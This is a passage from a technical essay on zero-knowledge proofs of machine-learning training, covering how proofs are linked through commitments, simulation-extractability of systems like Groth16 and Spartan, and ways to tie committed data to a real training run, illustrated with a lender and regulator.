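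Each proof shows only that some opening of a commitment has a certain property, but people who rely on the proofs want to know that they all concern the same model.

### Linking proofs through the commitment

The statement in June consists of c_w, the application a and the score b. The witness is a list of weights w' and randomness r' such that Com(w'; r') = c_w and a network with weights w' gives application a the score b. As with two proofs about one dataset, we can extract a witness from each proof, and because the commitment is binding, w' must equal the w from the training proof. The applicant's score therefore came from weights that the approved algorithm produced.

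The same comparison links the September proof through c_w and the December proof through c_D. It also works across firms. If the mortgage company had started from different weights that also open c_w, the two firms and the two extractors would together form an efficient program that breaks binding, even if the firms had planned the fraud jointly.

The comparison requires both proofs to use the same commitment, which is not always convenient. Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, designed a protocol for a bank that suspects another firm of training on the bank's customer records. The firm commits to its data column by column for the training proof, and again row by row for a check of which records belong to the bank. Sharma assumes that both commitments contain the same table, and lists a proof of this as the most urgent future work. Without that proof,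 the firm could commit to columns of stolen records and rows of harmless ones. The training proof would be valid, and the check would find nothing. The extractors would return two different tables without breaking binding, because each table opens a different commitment.

One way to close the gap is to compare the tables at a random point. After the firm has published both commitments, the auditor picks numbers a and b, and the firm proves the value of a weighted sum from each commitment, in which the entry in row i and column j has weight a^i · b^j, counting from zero. Modulo 11 with a = 2 and b = 3, a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) gives

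1 + 2·3 + 3·2 + 4·6 = 37 ≡ 4

and a table with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives 85, or 8. Modulo a large prime, two different tables almost never give the same sum.

By June the lender has c_w, the March proof and everything else it has computed, so the second extractor must also work whatever prior information the prover holds. An extractor that exists only by assumption can fail here, because the prior information might include an obfuscated program that outputs valid proofs, and there may be no efficient way to get a witness out of it. An extractor that reads hash queries can fail for a simpler reason. If c_w is the root of a Merkle tree, the lender hashed the weights in March, so its June queries may not include them. The extractor then needs the March queries too, unless the June proof commits to the weights again and shows that they hash to c_w.

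### Training first, audits later

ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, takes this last approach. The first stage, ZkAudit-T, produces the training proofs and a hash of the final weights. In the second stage, ZkAudit-I, a user sends a function F of the data and weights. The trainer computes F, publishes the result, and proves that it is correct. The circuit for this proof hashes the weights again, and anyone can check that this hash matches the one from the first stage.

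One of the audits was for users of a film recommender who might suspect the provider of suppressing an item. It used a random sample of the other items to estimate where the model, trained on 900,188 ratings, ranked that item. With 600 samples, the estimate was accurate to within 5 percentage points and cost $0.42 in computing time; with 14,979, it was accurate to within 1 point and cost $10.59. (By the usual formula, these sample sizes correspond to 90% confidence.) The provider must not control the randomness used to choose the sample, or it could pick comparisons in its own favour. In another audit, on 1,020 photographs of flowers, the trainer proved for $108 that no training image resembled a copyright holder's picture.

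An audit reveals the value of F, and zero knowledge hides only what cannot be inferred from that value. An auditor who asks whether a particular 16-bit weight is above a threshold learns one bit. Sixteen such questions, each halving the remaining range, reveal the weight exactly. The trainer therefore has to keep track of the audits it has answered, and may have to refuse some.

*ZKPROV* omits the first stage. Its proof accompanies a language model's answer and ties that answer to a dataset approved by an authority, but does not prove the individual training steps. An extractor might be able to extract the weights behind the answer and a signed description of the dataset from such a proof, but no training equation connects the two. *ZKPROV* instead offers what it calls statistical guarantees.

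### Whose knowledge the extractor finds

So far the question has been whether two proofs concern the same weights. Now suppose the lender is honest, its proofs are on a public website, and the mortgage company never had a licence. If the company publishes a commitment c_v and an accepted proof that it knows the weights in c_v, does it actually know them?

Knowledge soundness doesn't settle this. The company has read the lender's proofs, which use the same hash function and public parameters as its own. We could treat the lender and the company as a single program and run the extractor on it. The extractor would return a valid witness, which is enough to link two proofs, but it might get that witness from the lender's part of the program.

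A small proof shows how this can happen. The lender has committed to the number m = 4 with randomness r = 2 in the toy group, using g = 2 and h = 3, so c = 2^4 · 3^2 ≡ 6 (mod 23). To prove that it knows an opening, it uses a version of Schnorr's protocol with two exponents. It picks random k and l, computes t = g^k · h^l, gets a challenge e, and answers

z = k + e·m and u = l + e·r (mod 11)

The verifier checks that g^z · h^u = t · c^e. With k = 5 and l = 1, the first message is t = 96 ≡ 4. Suppose the lender mistakenly computes the challenge from t alone, and e = H(4) = 3. The answers are then z = 17 ≡ 6 and u = 7. The check succeeds because 2^6 · 3^7 and 4 · 6^3 both leave a remainder of 13.

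The company copies this proof, adds e · 1 = 3 to z, which gives 9, and claims that the proof is about 6 · 2 = 12. The check still succeeds, since 2^9 · 3^7 and 4 · 12^3 both leave 12. In general, adding eδ to z multiplies both sides of the equation by g^(eδ), so a proof for c becomes a proof for c · g^δ, which is a commitment to m + δ. The company has therefore passed the check for 12 without knowing its opening, which is 5 with randomness 2.

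If we run the extractor on the lender and the company together and change the challenge to 8, the lender's answer becomes 5 + 32 = 37 ≡ 4, and the company turns it into 4 + 8 = 12 ≡ 1. The extractor computes

(1 − 9) / (8 − 3) = 3/5 ≡ 3 · 9 = 27 ≡ 5 (mod 11)

This is the correct message, so the extractor has done its job. But all the information about it came from the lender.

If c_w uses a separate base for each weight, the company can shift every weight in it by any amount it chooses. It could announce a model that differs from the lender's in every weight and prove that it knows the weights, without having seen any of them. A training proof is harder to alter this way because the shifted weights would usually violate the training equation. The altered statement must still be true, so the parts at risk are those the equation doesn't constrain, such as a name or a date.

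The remedy is to include c when computing the challenge. Suppose H(6, 4) = 3, which leaves the lender's proof unchanged, and H(12, 4) = 8. The company then needs the answer k + 8(m + 1), but the lender's proof contains only k + 3m. The difference is 5m + 8, so a company that could compute the new answer from the lender's could also compute m. Faust, Kohlweiss and colleagues proved in 2012 that, under mild conditions, the Fiat–Shamir transform gives this kind of protection in the random oracle model.

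Conversations with a live verifier lack this protection. If the regulator picks the challenge itself, the company can pass the lender's t to the regulator and the regulator's e back to the lender, then add eδ to the lender's answer. This works even though the regulator knows the statement is about 12, because its challenge doesn't depend on the statement. A regulator who sends its own challenges to avoid relying on a hash function therefore has to make sure the firm it is talking to isn't relaying messages from another. Dolev, Dwork and Naor first treated this problem formally in 1991 and called such protocols *malleable*.

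### Extraction in the presence of simulated proofs

To show that the company knows something by itself, the security argument has to remove the lender's secrets from the experiment. It can do so in steps:

1. Start with the real situation, in which the company reads the lender's proofs and publishes its own.
2. Replace the lender's proofs by simulated ones, which need no witness. By zero knowledge, no efficient test notices the change.
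3. Replace c_w by a commitment to a list of zeros. By hiding, no efficient test notices this either.
4. Extract the weights v from the company's proof.

After step 3, nothing in the experiment depends on the lender's weights, so v can be a shifted copy of them only by chance. If v had been a shifted copy in step 1, running the extractor and comparing its output with w would be an efficient way to detect one of the changes.

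The argument requires an extractor that still works after step 2, which ordinary knowledge soundness doesn't guarantee. A simulator can produce proofs without a witness only because it has a power that no real prover has, such as a trapdoor or control over the random oracle's answers. In step 2 the company sees simulated proofs, and it might be able to turn one into a new proof for which no witness exists.

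*Simulation-extractability* is the property that extraction works even then. Its definition is a game:

1. We set up the proof system and give the adversary the public parameters.
2. The adversary may request simulated proofs of any statements it likes, including false ones. We record each statement with its proof.
3. The adversary outputs a statement x and a proof π.
4. The extractor tries to compute a witness for x.

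The adversary wins if the verifier accepts π, the extractor fails, and the adversary's output is new. In the *weak* form of the game, the adversary must never have requested a proof of x. In the *strong* form, only the pair (x, π) has to be new, so a different proof of an old statement also counts. A proof system is simulation-extractable if every efficient adversary wins with at most negligible probability. The game allows false statements because steps like the third one above can make the lender's statement false.

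The definition developed in stages. In 1999, Sahai constructed proofs that resisted alteration as long as the adversary had seen no more than a fixed number of them. The public random string grew with the square of that number. He also defined *simulation soundness*, which requires that simulated proofs don't help anyone prove a false statement. Like ordinary soundness, this rules out almost nothing for the lender's commitments. In 2001, *Robust Non-Interactive Zero Knowledge*, by De Santis, Di Crescenzo and colleagues, removed the limit on the number of proofs and required a way to extract a witness for whatever the adversary proves. Groth's 2006 paper, *Simulation-Sound NIZK Proofs for a Practical Language and Constant Size Group Signatures*, moved from general constructions to groups with a bilinear map, which made such proofs much shorter.

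Groth16, a 2016 proof system that blockchains use widely, has the weak form but not the strong one. A Groth16 proof contains three group elements, and the verifier's equation depends on the exponents of the first two, a and b, only through their product. Anyone can therefore square the first element and take the square root of the second. This gives a different valid proof of the same statement, which rules out the strong form. For example, modulo 11, it changes a = 4 and b = 5 into 8 and 8, and both pairs have the product 9. *Another Look at Extraction and Randomization of Groth's zk-SNARK*, by Baghery, Kohlweiss and colleagues, proves that Groth16 has the weak form. Its extractor either finds a witness or identifies the one simulated proof that the adversary altered.

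The weak form is enough for the regulator, who cares only about which statements are proven. The strong form matters if someone identifies proofs by their hashes. A registry that counts audits by proof hash would count an altered copy of a proof as a second audit. Bitcoin once had this weakness, because people could alter a transaction's signature, and therefore its identifier, without changing the payment. Dao and Grubbs, in *Spartan and Bulletproofs are simulation-extractable (for free!)*, mention a study that linked more than 300,000 bitcoins to such attacks.

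### Copying the whole proof

Both forms of the game exclude an adversary that returns a simulated proof unchanged, because no definition could require a witness in that case. De Santis and colleagues write that their adversary can prove nothing new "except for copying proofs in their entirety". The mortgage company can therefore download c_D, c_w and the training proof and put them on its own website, and every check will succeed even though the company knows nothing about the model.

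To prevent this, the lender adds its name to the statement:

x = (name, c_D, c_w, Train)

If the company copies the proof under the lender's name, readers can see whose it is. If it changes the name, x becomes a new statement, so even the weak form of simulation-extractability applies, and the extractor must be able to get the data and weights from the company. The name should be one that others can check, such as the public key the firm uses to sign its filings. The statement should also include a date and a purpose, so that nobody can present last year's fairness proof as this year's.

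The training equation doesn't use the name, but the proof must still depend on it. In systems based on the Fiat–Shamir transform, the hash includes the name. In Groth16, the verifier raises fixed group elements to the public values and multiplies the results. If a public value appears in none of the circuit's equations, its fixed element is the identity, so changing the value doesn't affect the check. Designers therefore add an equation that serves no other purpose, such as one that squares the name.

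None of this stops a lender that wants to help the mortgage company. The lender knows the witness, so it can produce a proof with the mortgage company's name in the statement and hand it over. No cryptographic definition distinguishes a company that knows the witness from one that gets the proof from a willing supplier who does.

### Which proof systems have the property

For many systems, researchers proved knowledge soundness first and studied protection against altered proofs later. They have generally found that the systems provide this protection, in most cases without any change.

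Dao and Grubbs proved the strong form for Spartan and Bulletproofs. For each system, they found a simulator that manipulates the random oracle at a single challenge, which in Spartan is the last one. They also showed that once this challenge is fixed, an efficient prover can finish the proof in only one way. A prover that reuses a simulated proof up to that point can therefore only produce a copy of it. If the prover changes anything earlier, it gets a fresh challenge from the oracle, and the ordinary extractor works.

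The opening proof from the toy group shows why "efficient" matters here. The answers to t = 4 and e = 3 were z = 6 and u = 7. Someone who knows that 3 = 2^8 can add 8 to z and subtract 1 from u, which gives 3 and 6 modulo 11. The product 2^3 · 3^6 leaves the same remainder as 8 · 16 = 128, which is again 13. A second pair of answers that completes the same proof therefore reveals the discrete logarithm of h.

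These guarantees are numerically weak, as Dao and Grubbs acknowledge, because their extractor works by rewinding the prover and running it again many times. For a proof about 2^23 weights with four challenges per round, these runs take more computation than finding a discrete logarithm directly once the prover computes about 2^41 hashes. A modern graphics card can compute that many hashes in minutes.

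*What Makes Fiat–Shamir zkSNARKs (Updatable SRS) Simulation Extractable?* (Ganesh, Khoshakhlagh and colleagues, 2021) proved simulation extractability for Plonk, Sonic and Marlin, which use KZG commitments. In a KZG commitment, the public parameters are powers of a secret number that nobody should know, and the commitment is a single group element that represents the polynomial's value at that number. *How to Compile Polynomial IOP into Simulation-Extractable SNARKs* (2023) extended the approach to the usual way of building short proofs from polynomial commitments. It splits the property into three parts that one can check separately: knowledge soundness, a limited form of the single-completion condition, and a simulator that doesn't use the trapdoor behind the parameters. The last part matters because extractors for such systems typically work only if nobody uses the trapdoor.

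KZG parameters are created by many parties in turn, each multiplying the secret number by a secret number of its own, so the result stays unknown if at least one of them is honest. Each turn produces a new version of the parameters, related to the last. Khoshakhlagh (2025), in *Revisiting Simulation Extractability in the Updatable Setting*, showed that the earlier definitions overlooked adversaries who see proofs under one version and reuse or alter them under another. The systems he examined are safe if the challenge hash covers the parameters for the specific circuit. The lender should therefore publish its March and June proofs with a record of the version each one uses.

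| Proof system | What the proof of simulation-extractability assumes | Shown by |
|---|---|---|
| Groth16 (weak form) | Algebraic provers, a variant of the discrete logarithm assumption | Baghery and colleagues |
| Plonk, Sonic, Marlin | Random oracle model, algebraic group model | Ganesh and colleagues |
| Bulletproofs, Spartan (strong form) | Random oracle model, discrete logarithms are hard to compute | Dao and Grubbs |

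### Training protocols and recursion

A theorem about Plonk or Spartan covers a single proof, but a training protocol also contains commitments, links between steps and later audits. The security claims for these protocols generally don't include simulation-extractability. In the definition used by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the adversary outputs a statement and a proof but never sees anyone else's statements or proofs. Their protocol, ZkAudit, could still gain a good deal from its proof system, halo2, which descends from Plonk, if halo2's changes to Plonk preserve simulation-extractability. The statement of every step would also have to include the trainer's name, because a thief could otherwise copy the first 9,000 step proofs from another trainer. The security games of Garg and colleagues and of *zkLLMPoT* also give the adversary no simulated proofs. Melissaris and colleagues avoid public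 copying because only a verifier with the secret Δ can check their proofs.

Recursion complicates the definition. A recursive circuit accepts any valid proof of the earlier steps, including one that somebody else published. In a binary tree, the witness for a parent proof consists of the two proofs below it and contains no weights. If the lender has published one proof for the first half of its run and another for the second half, the mortgage company can merge them into a proof of the whole run, which is a new statement. The extractor recovers the two proofs from the company but cannot extract weights from them, because both are simulated in the security argument.

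Names help here too, if each proof at the bottom of the tree includes its maker's name and the circuit for each parent proof checks that both children have the same name as the parent. The company then can't merge the lender's proofs under its own name.

Adding a step to a chain requires the weights before and after the update, so only a company with the weights can do it. A mortgage company that licenses the lender's weights can fine-tune them by adding its own steps after the lender's final proof. A sensible definition has to let the extractor stop when it reaches the lender's proof and recover only the data and weights for the mortgage company's steps. The statement could then list who is responsible for which steps, such as the lender for steps 1 to 10,000 and the mortgage company for the next 500.

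Proving such a property for a deployed system is even harder, because the recursive circuit contains a real hash function, while the theorems assume an oracle. Dao and Grubbs expect their techniques to extend to Halo and Nova, two recursive systems based on discrete logarithms, but left this to future work.

### An ideal intermediary for many proofs

Another approach defines what the lender's whole series of proofs should achieve and derives the requirements from that. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues) builds on an imaginary trusted intermediary much like the one Melissaris and colleagues use. The prover deposits a secret with the intermediary once, and the intermediary can then confirm any number of claims about it, so the proofs in March, June and September all concern the same deposit by definition.

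Unusually, their training proof checks the gradient at the deposited weights w instead of following the run step by step. It applies to models such as logistic regression, where the loss has a single lowest point w\*. If the loss includes the penalty (λ/2) · ‖w‖², the distance from w to w\* is at most the length of the gradient at w divided by λ. For λ = 0.5 and a gradient of length 0.01, that distance is at most 0.02. The circuit only has to compute the gradient once and check its length, so the proof is another check on the deposited data and weights, much like a fairness audit.

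A real protocol has to replace the intermediary without losing its guarantees, even if the lender runs other protocols at the same time. *Universal composability*, which Canetti introduced in 2001, is the standard definition of this requirement. It adds an *environment*, an arbitrary program that sets everyone's inputs, reads their outputs and exchanges messages with the adversary throughout. The protocol is secure if, for every adversary, there is a simulator such that no environment can distinguish the real protocol with the adversary from the intermediary with the simulator. A designer can then analyse a large system as if it contained the intermediary, and substitute the real protocol afterwards.

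The definition is demanding because the simulator can't rewind the environment. When a dishonest lender makes a deposit, the simulator has to find the secret immediately, in a single run, using one method that works for every lender. Most extractors for short proofs don't meet these requirements, so Tan and colleagues are too optimistic for universal composability when they remark that most proof systems, including Groth16, can efficiently serve as the intermediary. Baghery and colleagues' extractor for Groth16 depends on the adversary's program, and they had to modify the system to get one that doesn't. Dao and Grubbs note that simulation-extractability in the random oracle model doesn't imply universal composability.

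The two modifications by Baghery and colleagues both attach an encryption of the witness. In the first, the circuit checks the encryption, which makes the circuit larger. In the second, the encrypted values enter the verification equation directly, which adds almost no work for the prover but makes proofs slightly longer and verification slightly slower. This trade-off is good for a password or a payment, but a ciphertext for 40 MB of weights would be far larger than Groth16's proof of about 200 bytes.

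In 2024, Chiesa and Fenzi proved that two standard constructions of short hash-based proofs are universally composable in the random oracle model without modification. One is Micali's, and many deployed systems follow the other. Their extractor reads the witness from the prover's hash queries, so it runs the prover only once and needs no ciphertext. The result holds even against provers with unlimited computing power, as long as they make a limited number of queries. For the lender, such a proof of each audit, with a Merkle root as c_w, comes closest to the ideal intermediary. The theorem no longer applies when a recursive circuit has to compute the hash.

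### One proof for everything

The lender could also avoid linking separate proofs by using a single circuit to check the training equation, the difference in approval rates and the absence of an ethnicity column, all with the same D and w. The extractor then returns one witness that satisfies every condition, so the conclusion doesn't depend on binding or on two extractors working together. This would also close the gap in Sharma's protocol, since one circuit could check both of the firm's commitments against the same table. But the joint proof still needs simulation-extractability once it is public, because others can try to alter it.

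Joint proofs can't cover questions that arise later. The applicant who complains in June wasn't a customer in March, so the lender would have to prove the training again to include her score in a joint proof. Repeating that proof can be expensive. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues report that, for their film recommender, an audit of how recommendations would change under different training conditions cost $8,456 and required two training runs. One training proof therefore costs at most about $4,200, some ten thousand times as much as the cheaper of the two ranking audits, which cost $0.42.

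## What ties the committed data to the real training run

A training proof with an extractor shows that the lender knows a dataset D and a seed s from which the approved algorithm produces the committed weights. But the lender may have invented D to fit weights that it trained on the purchased file. A regulator who cares about real borrowers therefore has to ask for more than the training equation. Several extra conditions can be added, each of which excludes a different false claim.

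### Dating the commitment

Registering c_D with a notary or on a public ledger prevents the lender from backdating a dataset. If the lender registers c_D in March and a rival publishes a model in May, the lender can't have constructed the registered data to fit the rival's weights.

The date c_D was registered doesn't show that the training came later. A lender could buy weights in January, construct a dataset for them in February, register c_D in March and publish c_w in April, with every date in the right order. To rule this out, the training has to depend on something nobody knew in March, such as a seed taken from a public source of random bits in April, which also prevents the lender from picking a convenient seed. A neural network trained from a new seed normally ends up with different weights, so training on the February dataset would almost certainly not produce the purchased ones,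 although nobody has proved this. A new seed doesn't help with linear regression trained to its minimum, because every seed leads to the same weights.

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, a notary can record the dataset commitment, a hash of the starting weights and a hash of a manifest before training starts. The manifest lists the data's sources and licences, the preprocessing code, the rule for choosing batches and the optimiser's settings. The circuit checks its own constants against the manifest, so the trainer can't change the learning rate schedule halfway through and then alter the manifest to match.

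### Tags and quotas

The same system limits how much of each kind of data the training uses. The trainer hashes every example together with tags for its source, licence and preprocessing, and the hashes become the leaves of a Merkle tree. A table M of zeros and ones sorts the examples into categories, and a list e_t marks the examples used in step t. For each epoch, the trainer proves that

Σ_t M · e_t ≤ γ

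where γ holds the limit for each category. Take five examples, of which the first and fourth are medical. The rows of M are then (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0, 1). If the epoch uses examples 1 and 2 in one step and 3 and 4 in the next, the totals are two medical examples and two others, which breaks a limit of one medical example. The verifier need not learn which examples the trainer used.

A quota proof rules out false claims about how often examples with a given tag entered the training, but it can't rule out false tags, because the trainer writes the tags. The lender could tag the purchased file as its own records and meet every quota. The notary's record would show only that the lender attached the tag before training.

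The check on each training step also leaves some room for cheating. The circuit rounds numbers and approximates functions such as softmax, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, so it accepts any new weight within a tolerance of the calculated one. The default number format has 14 binary digits after the point, so its smallest unit is 2^-14, or about 0.00006. Even a tolerance of one unit per step would let a trainer shift a weight by about 0.6 over 10,000 steps without any data to justify it, as long as the gradients didn't counteract the shift. A relation that prescribes the rounding exactly, like the one Melissaris and colleagues use for XGBoost, doesn't have this problem.

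*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* freezes the original model and trains only small added matrices, which keeps the circuit smaller. It reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove a step, a final proof of 4 to 6 MB, and verification in under 200 milliseconds. With batches of 64, one pass over 200,000 examples takes 3,125 steps, or 15 to 27 hours of proving. These times need independent confirmation. A comparison in *ZKPROV* lists 620 seconds for zkLLM, an earlier system that proves only language model inference.

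### A signature by the data's source

False tags are harder to use if someone other than the lender vouches for the records. For example, a credit bureau could sign them, and the lender would prove that D carries the bureau's signature. The lender could then include invented borrowers only with the bureau's help.

Whether the lender can leave out records depends on what the bureau signs. The model with a single weight ends up at the average repayment when trained to its minimum, so if four borrowers repaid 1, 2, 6 and 7, the weight should be 4. If the bureau signs each record separately, the lender can train on only the first two and get 1.5, or only the last two and get 6.5, using genuine records each time. Signing one commitment to the whole list prevents this, because leaving out a record changes the commitment and the signature no longer matches.

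The training equation must also use the signed dataset. *ZKPROV* is a case where it doesn't. An authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of its dataset, which consists of the root of a hash tree over the records, some attributes and some identifiers. The provider fine-tunes a base model with weights W_0 and gets weights W. With each answer to a user, it proves four things:

1. It knows the authority's signature on a committed description.
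2. A committed list ΔW equals W − W_0.
3. For each layer, a committed number B is the inner product of ΔW with a vector v, which the provider derives by hashing the randomness of its commitments.
4. A public hash covers the committed description, the user's question and the answer.

None of these is a statement about training. For any W, the difference W − W_0 has an inner product with v. Working modulo 11, let W_0 = (1, 2) and v = (4, 7). If fine-tuning on the hospital's records gives the weights (3, 5), the difference is (2, 3) and B is 8 + 21 = 29, or 7. If the provider instead buys the weights (9, 1) elsewhere, the difference is (8, −1) and B is 32 − 7 = 25, or 3, and these weights pass just as the fine-tuned ones do.

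A provider with one signed description can therefore attach it to any weights. The provider doesn't need the records, because the proof requires only the root of the tree. The answer isn't tied to the model either, since the hash in the fourth statement can be computed from any text, whether or not the model produced it.

The formal definition allows all of this. In the soundness game of *ZKPROV*, a dishonest provider wins only if its proof contains a signature on a description that the authority never signed. The main theorem also includes *dataset exposure binding*, meaning that the weights were derived under the influence of the named dataset. But its proof covers only forged signatures, wrong inner products, wrong differences and wrong hashes, and a provider can fine-tune on other data without any of these.

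The proofs are fast because they skip the training, but it is unclear how fast. One table in *ZKPROV* gives 1.45 seconds for a 32-layer model on a laptop. A second table gives exactly the same three times for one, two and three datasets as the first gives for 8, 16 and 32 layers, and a third lists 122 seconds. *ZKPROV* suggests adding a training proof such as Kaizen and a separate proof of inference. The signature would then be useful, provided that the circuit checks that the signed root belongs to the dataset in the training equation.

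### Inside or outside an authorised set

In Sharma's protocol, a bank suspects another firm of training on its customer records. The bank can't show the records to an auditor, because that might itself break European data protection law. Statistical membership tests produce only a score, and nobody can bound their rate of false accusations unless they have a comparable model trained without the record. Sharma therefore has the bank publish a commitment to its set of records before the training. The firm gives a training proof for its own committed dataset, and the auditor learns which of the firm's records are in the bank's set.

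The bank's commitment is a *zero-knowledge set*, a construction by Micali, Rabin and Kilian that allows proofs of absence as well as presence. Each record has a leaf in a binary tree with 128 levels. Nobody can build all 2^128 leaves, so the bank builds only the branches that lead to its records. It closes each empty branch with a commitment whose second base is the first raised to an exponent the bank knows. As in the toy group, whoever knows the exponent can open such a commitment to any value, so the bank can fill in an empty branch later, when someone asks about an absent record. A proof of presence has to show that the commitments along the path have no such trapdoor.

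Each record adds 20 KB and 4.5 milliseconds, however large the dataset is. For the 262,144 records in the experiment of Garg and colleagues, that would total 20 minutes and 5.2 GB, which is more than the 4 GB dataset. The training proof takes up to 80 KB and about 3 seconds per gradient step.

The lookup uses a public commitment to each record, so the same record must always give the same commitment. Anyone who can guess a complete record can therefore compute its commitment and look for it. Changing one digit of a record changes its commitment, so the lookup finds only exact copies.

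A larger difference is that if every record in D belongs to an authorised set, the lender can't have invented any of them, whereas a proof that no record belongs to a forbidden set leaves open that the lender invented them all. The firm in Sharma's example could train a linear model on the bank's records, then make up other customers whose labels produce the same weights, and the search would correctly find that none of them came from the bank. Restrictions on the labels make this harder, and a list of permitted records rules it out.

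Sharma also found that the linear-regression verifier failed to check that the errors followed from the labels. A record's error is its prediction minus its label, and its gradient is its input multiplied by that error. The verifier checked that the gradients followed from the errors, but a prover could enter false errors. In the one-weight model with w = 1, learning rate 1/2 and a borrower who repays 4, the correct error is −3 and the next weight is 2.5. A prover who entered −9 would get 5.5, as if the borrower had repaid 10. The committed labels could therefore be genuine, and even signed, without influencing the weights. An extractor would not have revealed the problem, because it returns a witness for the relation that the verifier checks. The repaired verifier checks the errors against the predictions and labels at a random point, where a false error passes with negligible probability.

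### Public training data

If D is public, the regulator can compute c_D itself, so the lender cannot choose the data, and anyone can see whether the borrowers are made up. If the seed and the starting weights are public too, only one list of weights satisfies the training equation, and the proof saves the regulator from repeating the run. Extraction is still necessary for the weights, since a hiding commitment c_w can open to other values.

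A lender can't publish its customers' repayment records, but a developer who trains a language model on openly available text may be able to publish its training data. As a compromise, the developer could draw its data from a public collection and keep the selection secret, but this brings back part of the problem because the developer can again choose examples that suit its purpose.

### Audits on data the provider hasn't seen

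Although publishing the training data helps the regulator, a lender that sees the audit data beforehand can use it to cheat. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* reports that a provider who knows the audit data in advance can pass with over 99% accuracy while its model is right on fewer than 30% of fresh samples, even if the provider also proves that it trained the model correctly. Simple statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data don't reliably expose this.

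The failure lies in the statement being proved, not in the proof system. The statement covered a particular list of applications, and the model did classify that list correctly, but the regulator wanted to know how the model treats new applicants from the same population. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* defines certification in terms of new examples like these, so the auditor draws its examples independently, and only after the provider has committed to the model, and to the training data if the property involves it.

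The definition combines this with extraction. If a provider passes the audit with probability p, an efficient extractor must, with probability at least p − κ, recover either a committed model that satisfies a slightly relaxed version of the property or two different openings of the same commitment. The relaxation is necessary because a finite sample can't measure a whole population exactly.

For accuracy, let t be the highest permitted error rate and δ a margin. The model passes if it errs on at most a fraction t + δ of the n audit examples. A model whose true error rate is at most t then fails with probability at most

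2 · e^(−2nδ²)

and a model whose true error rate exceeds t + 2δ passes with at most the same probability. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.02, the exponent is −8 and the bound is about 0.0007. If the limit is 5%, the regulator lets through models with up to 7% errors on the sample and can be confident that the true rate is no more than 9%. Halving the margin to 0.01 takes four times as many examples.

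These guarantees hold for one attempt. If the lender may submit a thousand bad models, each tested on a fresh sample, the bound allows a probability of about one half that at least one passes. The auditor should therefore count failed attempts. It also needs new data for each attempt, because the provider normally sees the examples during the audit. Alternatively, the auditor can hide the examples with secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result together without revealing their data, or keep auditing after deployment with real users' queries.

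*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* tests nine earlier certification systems against this standard and finds three resistant. In the accuracy proofs of Kang and colleagues, the provider commits to its model before the client reveals the test data. FairProof certifies fairness separately for each client's own case. OATH checks a sample first, but can fall back on the queries that clients send later. Three other systems prove the accuracy of decision trees, image networks and support vector machines. Their security depends on when the provider sees the test data. Their descriptions don't specify this, although they mention public datasets. P2NIA and Confidential-PROFITT, which certify fairness, and Confidential-DPproof, which certifies a form of private training, are vulnerable because their certificates rely on data that the provider supplies. Even the resistant systems' guarantees cover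 only the examples they check. Extending them to the population would take a further calculation like the one for accuracy.

### Proving where the weights ended up

An audit on fresh data ignores how the weights came about. The gradient check of Tan and colleagues takes a middle course, because it ignores the path but keeps the dataset. Its bound on the distance from the weights to the optimum follows from convexity. Suppose the training minimises

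F(w) = L(w) + (λ/2) · ‖w‖²

where L is a convex loss and the second term penalises large weights. Convexity means that the gradient of L never turns against the direction of travel, so (∇L(w) − ∇L(w\*)) · (w − w\*) is at least zero for the optimum w\*. The penalty adds λ · ‖w − w\*‖² to this product. The gradient of F is zero at w\*, which leaves

λ · ‖w − w\*‖² ≤ ∇F(w) · (w − w\*) ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖ · ‖w − w\*‖

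The last step holds because an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. Dividing by λ · ‖w − w\*‖ gives

‖w − w\*‖ ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖ / λ

For the one-weight model with borrowers who repay 2 and 4 and λ = 0.5, the gradient at w is 1.5w − 3, so the optimum is w = 2. At w = 2.01 the gradient is 0.015. The formula guarantees a distance from the optimum of at most 0.03, and the true distance is 0.01.

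Tan and colleagues report that their circuit is up to 246 times smaller than one that verifies the whole training process, because it evaluates a single gradient. Their method also deals with the lender that tries thousands of seeds, because every candidate must lie within the same small distance of the same optimum. However, this distance is small only if λ is not too small. When λ is 0.0001, a gradient of length 0.01 guarantees only that the distance is at most 100.

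Deep networks have no such bound, since their losses aren't convex. For example, (w² − 1)² has a zero gradient at w = 0, a local maximum between its two minima. A small gradient therefore doesn't establish that a network's weights are good, or that they are close to those another run would find.

With this method too, the lender must tie the committed data to the real training run, because the optimum depends on D. If the lender wants the weight 6, it can commit to invented borrowers who repay 9 on average. The gradient is then 1.5w − 9, which is zero at 6, so the proof is accepted. The method therefore needs the dates, signatures and authorised sets as much as a proof that follows every step does.

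*zkLLMPoT* also leaves out the dataset and proves the loss of committed weights on evaluation texts. The auditor supplies the text sequences only after the trainer commits to the weights. If the loss on a sequence always lies between 0 and 10, the earlier formula applies with the margin divided by 10, so 10,000 random sequences are enough to estimate the average loss to within 0.2 with the same confidence.

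Despite the PoT in its name, this no longer proves that any particular training took place. The statement contains no training data, seed or number of steps, so a firm that bought the weights can prove it too. When the claim compares two checkpoints, the proof shows that the later one has a lower loss, but not which text or how much computation reduced the loss.

### Claims about history and claims about results

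Whether this is a loss depends on what the regulator or customer wants to know. A publisher who licenses books to a developer wants to be sure that the developer copied nothing else. Thudi and colleagues showed that the same weights may be consistent with training on a record and with training without it, so no test of the finished model can rule out other copying. A training proof over an authorised set comes closest to ruling it out, especially if the seed is drawn after the commitment. The proof shows only that the weights can come from the licensed books, but a developer who got them some other way would have needed an extraordinary coincidence.

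A claim about how much computation went into a model is also a claim about its history. If a proof covers every step from random starting weights to the final ones, the regulator can count the operations that this run requires, but not the computation used for discarded experiments or for producing the data. For example, a small model trained on text from a much larger one gets part of its ability from the larger model's training.

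A differentially private training algorithm adds enough noise that no single person's record has much influence on the outcome. This is a property of the algorithm, so it can't be determined from one set of weights. The noise calculation also relies on an assumption about how much each person contributes to the data, which a training proof doesn't check. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* acknowledges that its audit method doesn't carry over to this case. It suggests that each person sign their own record with a separate key, and leaves an efficient and provably secure version to future work.

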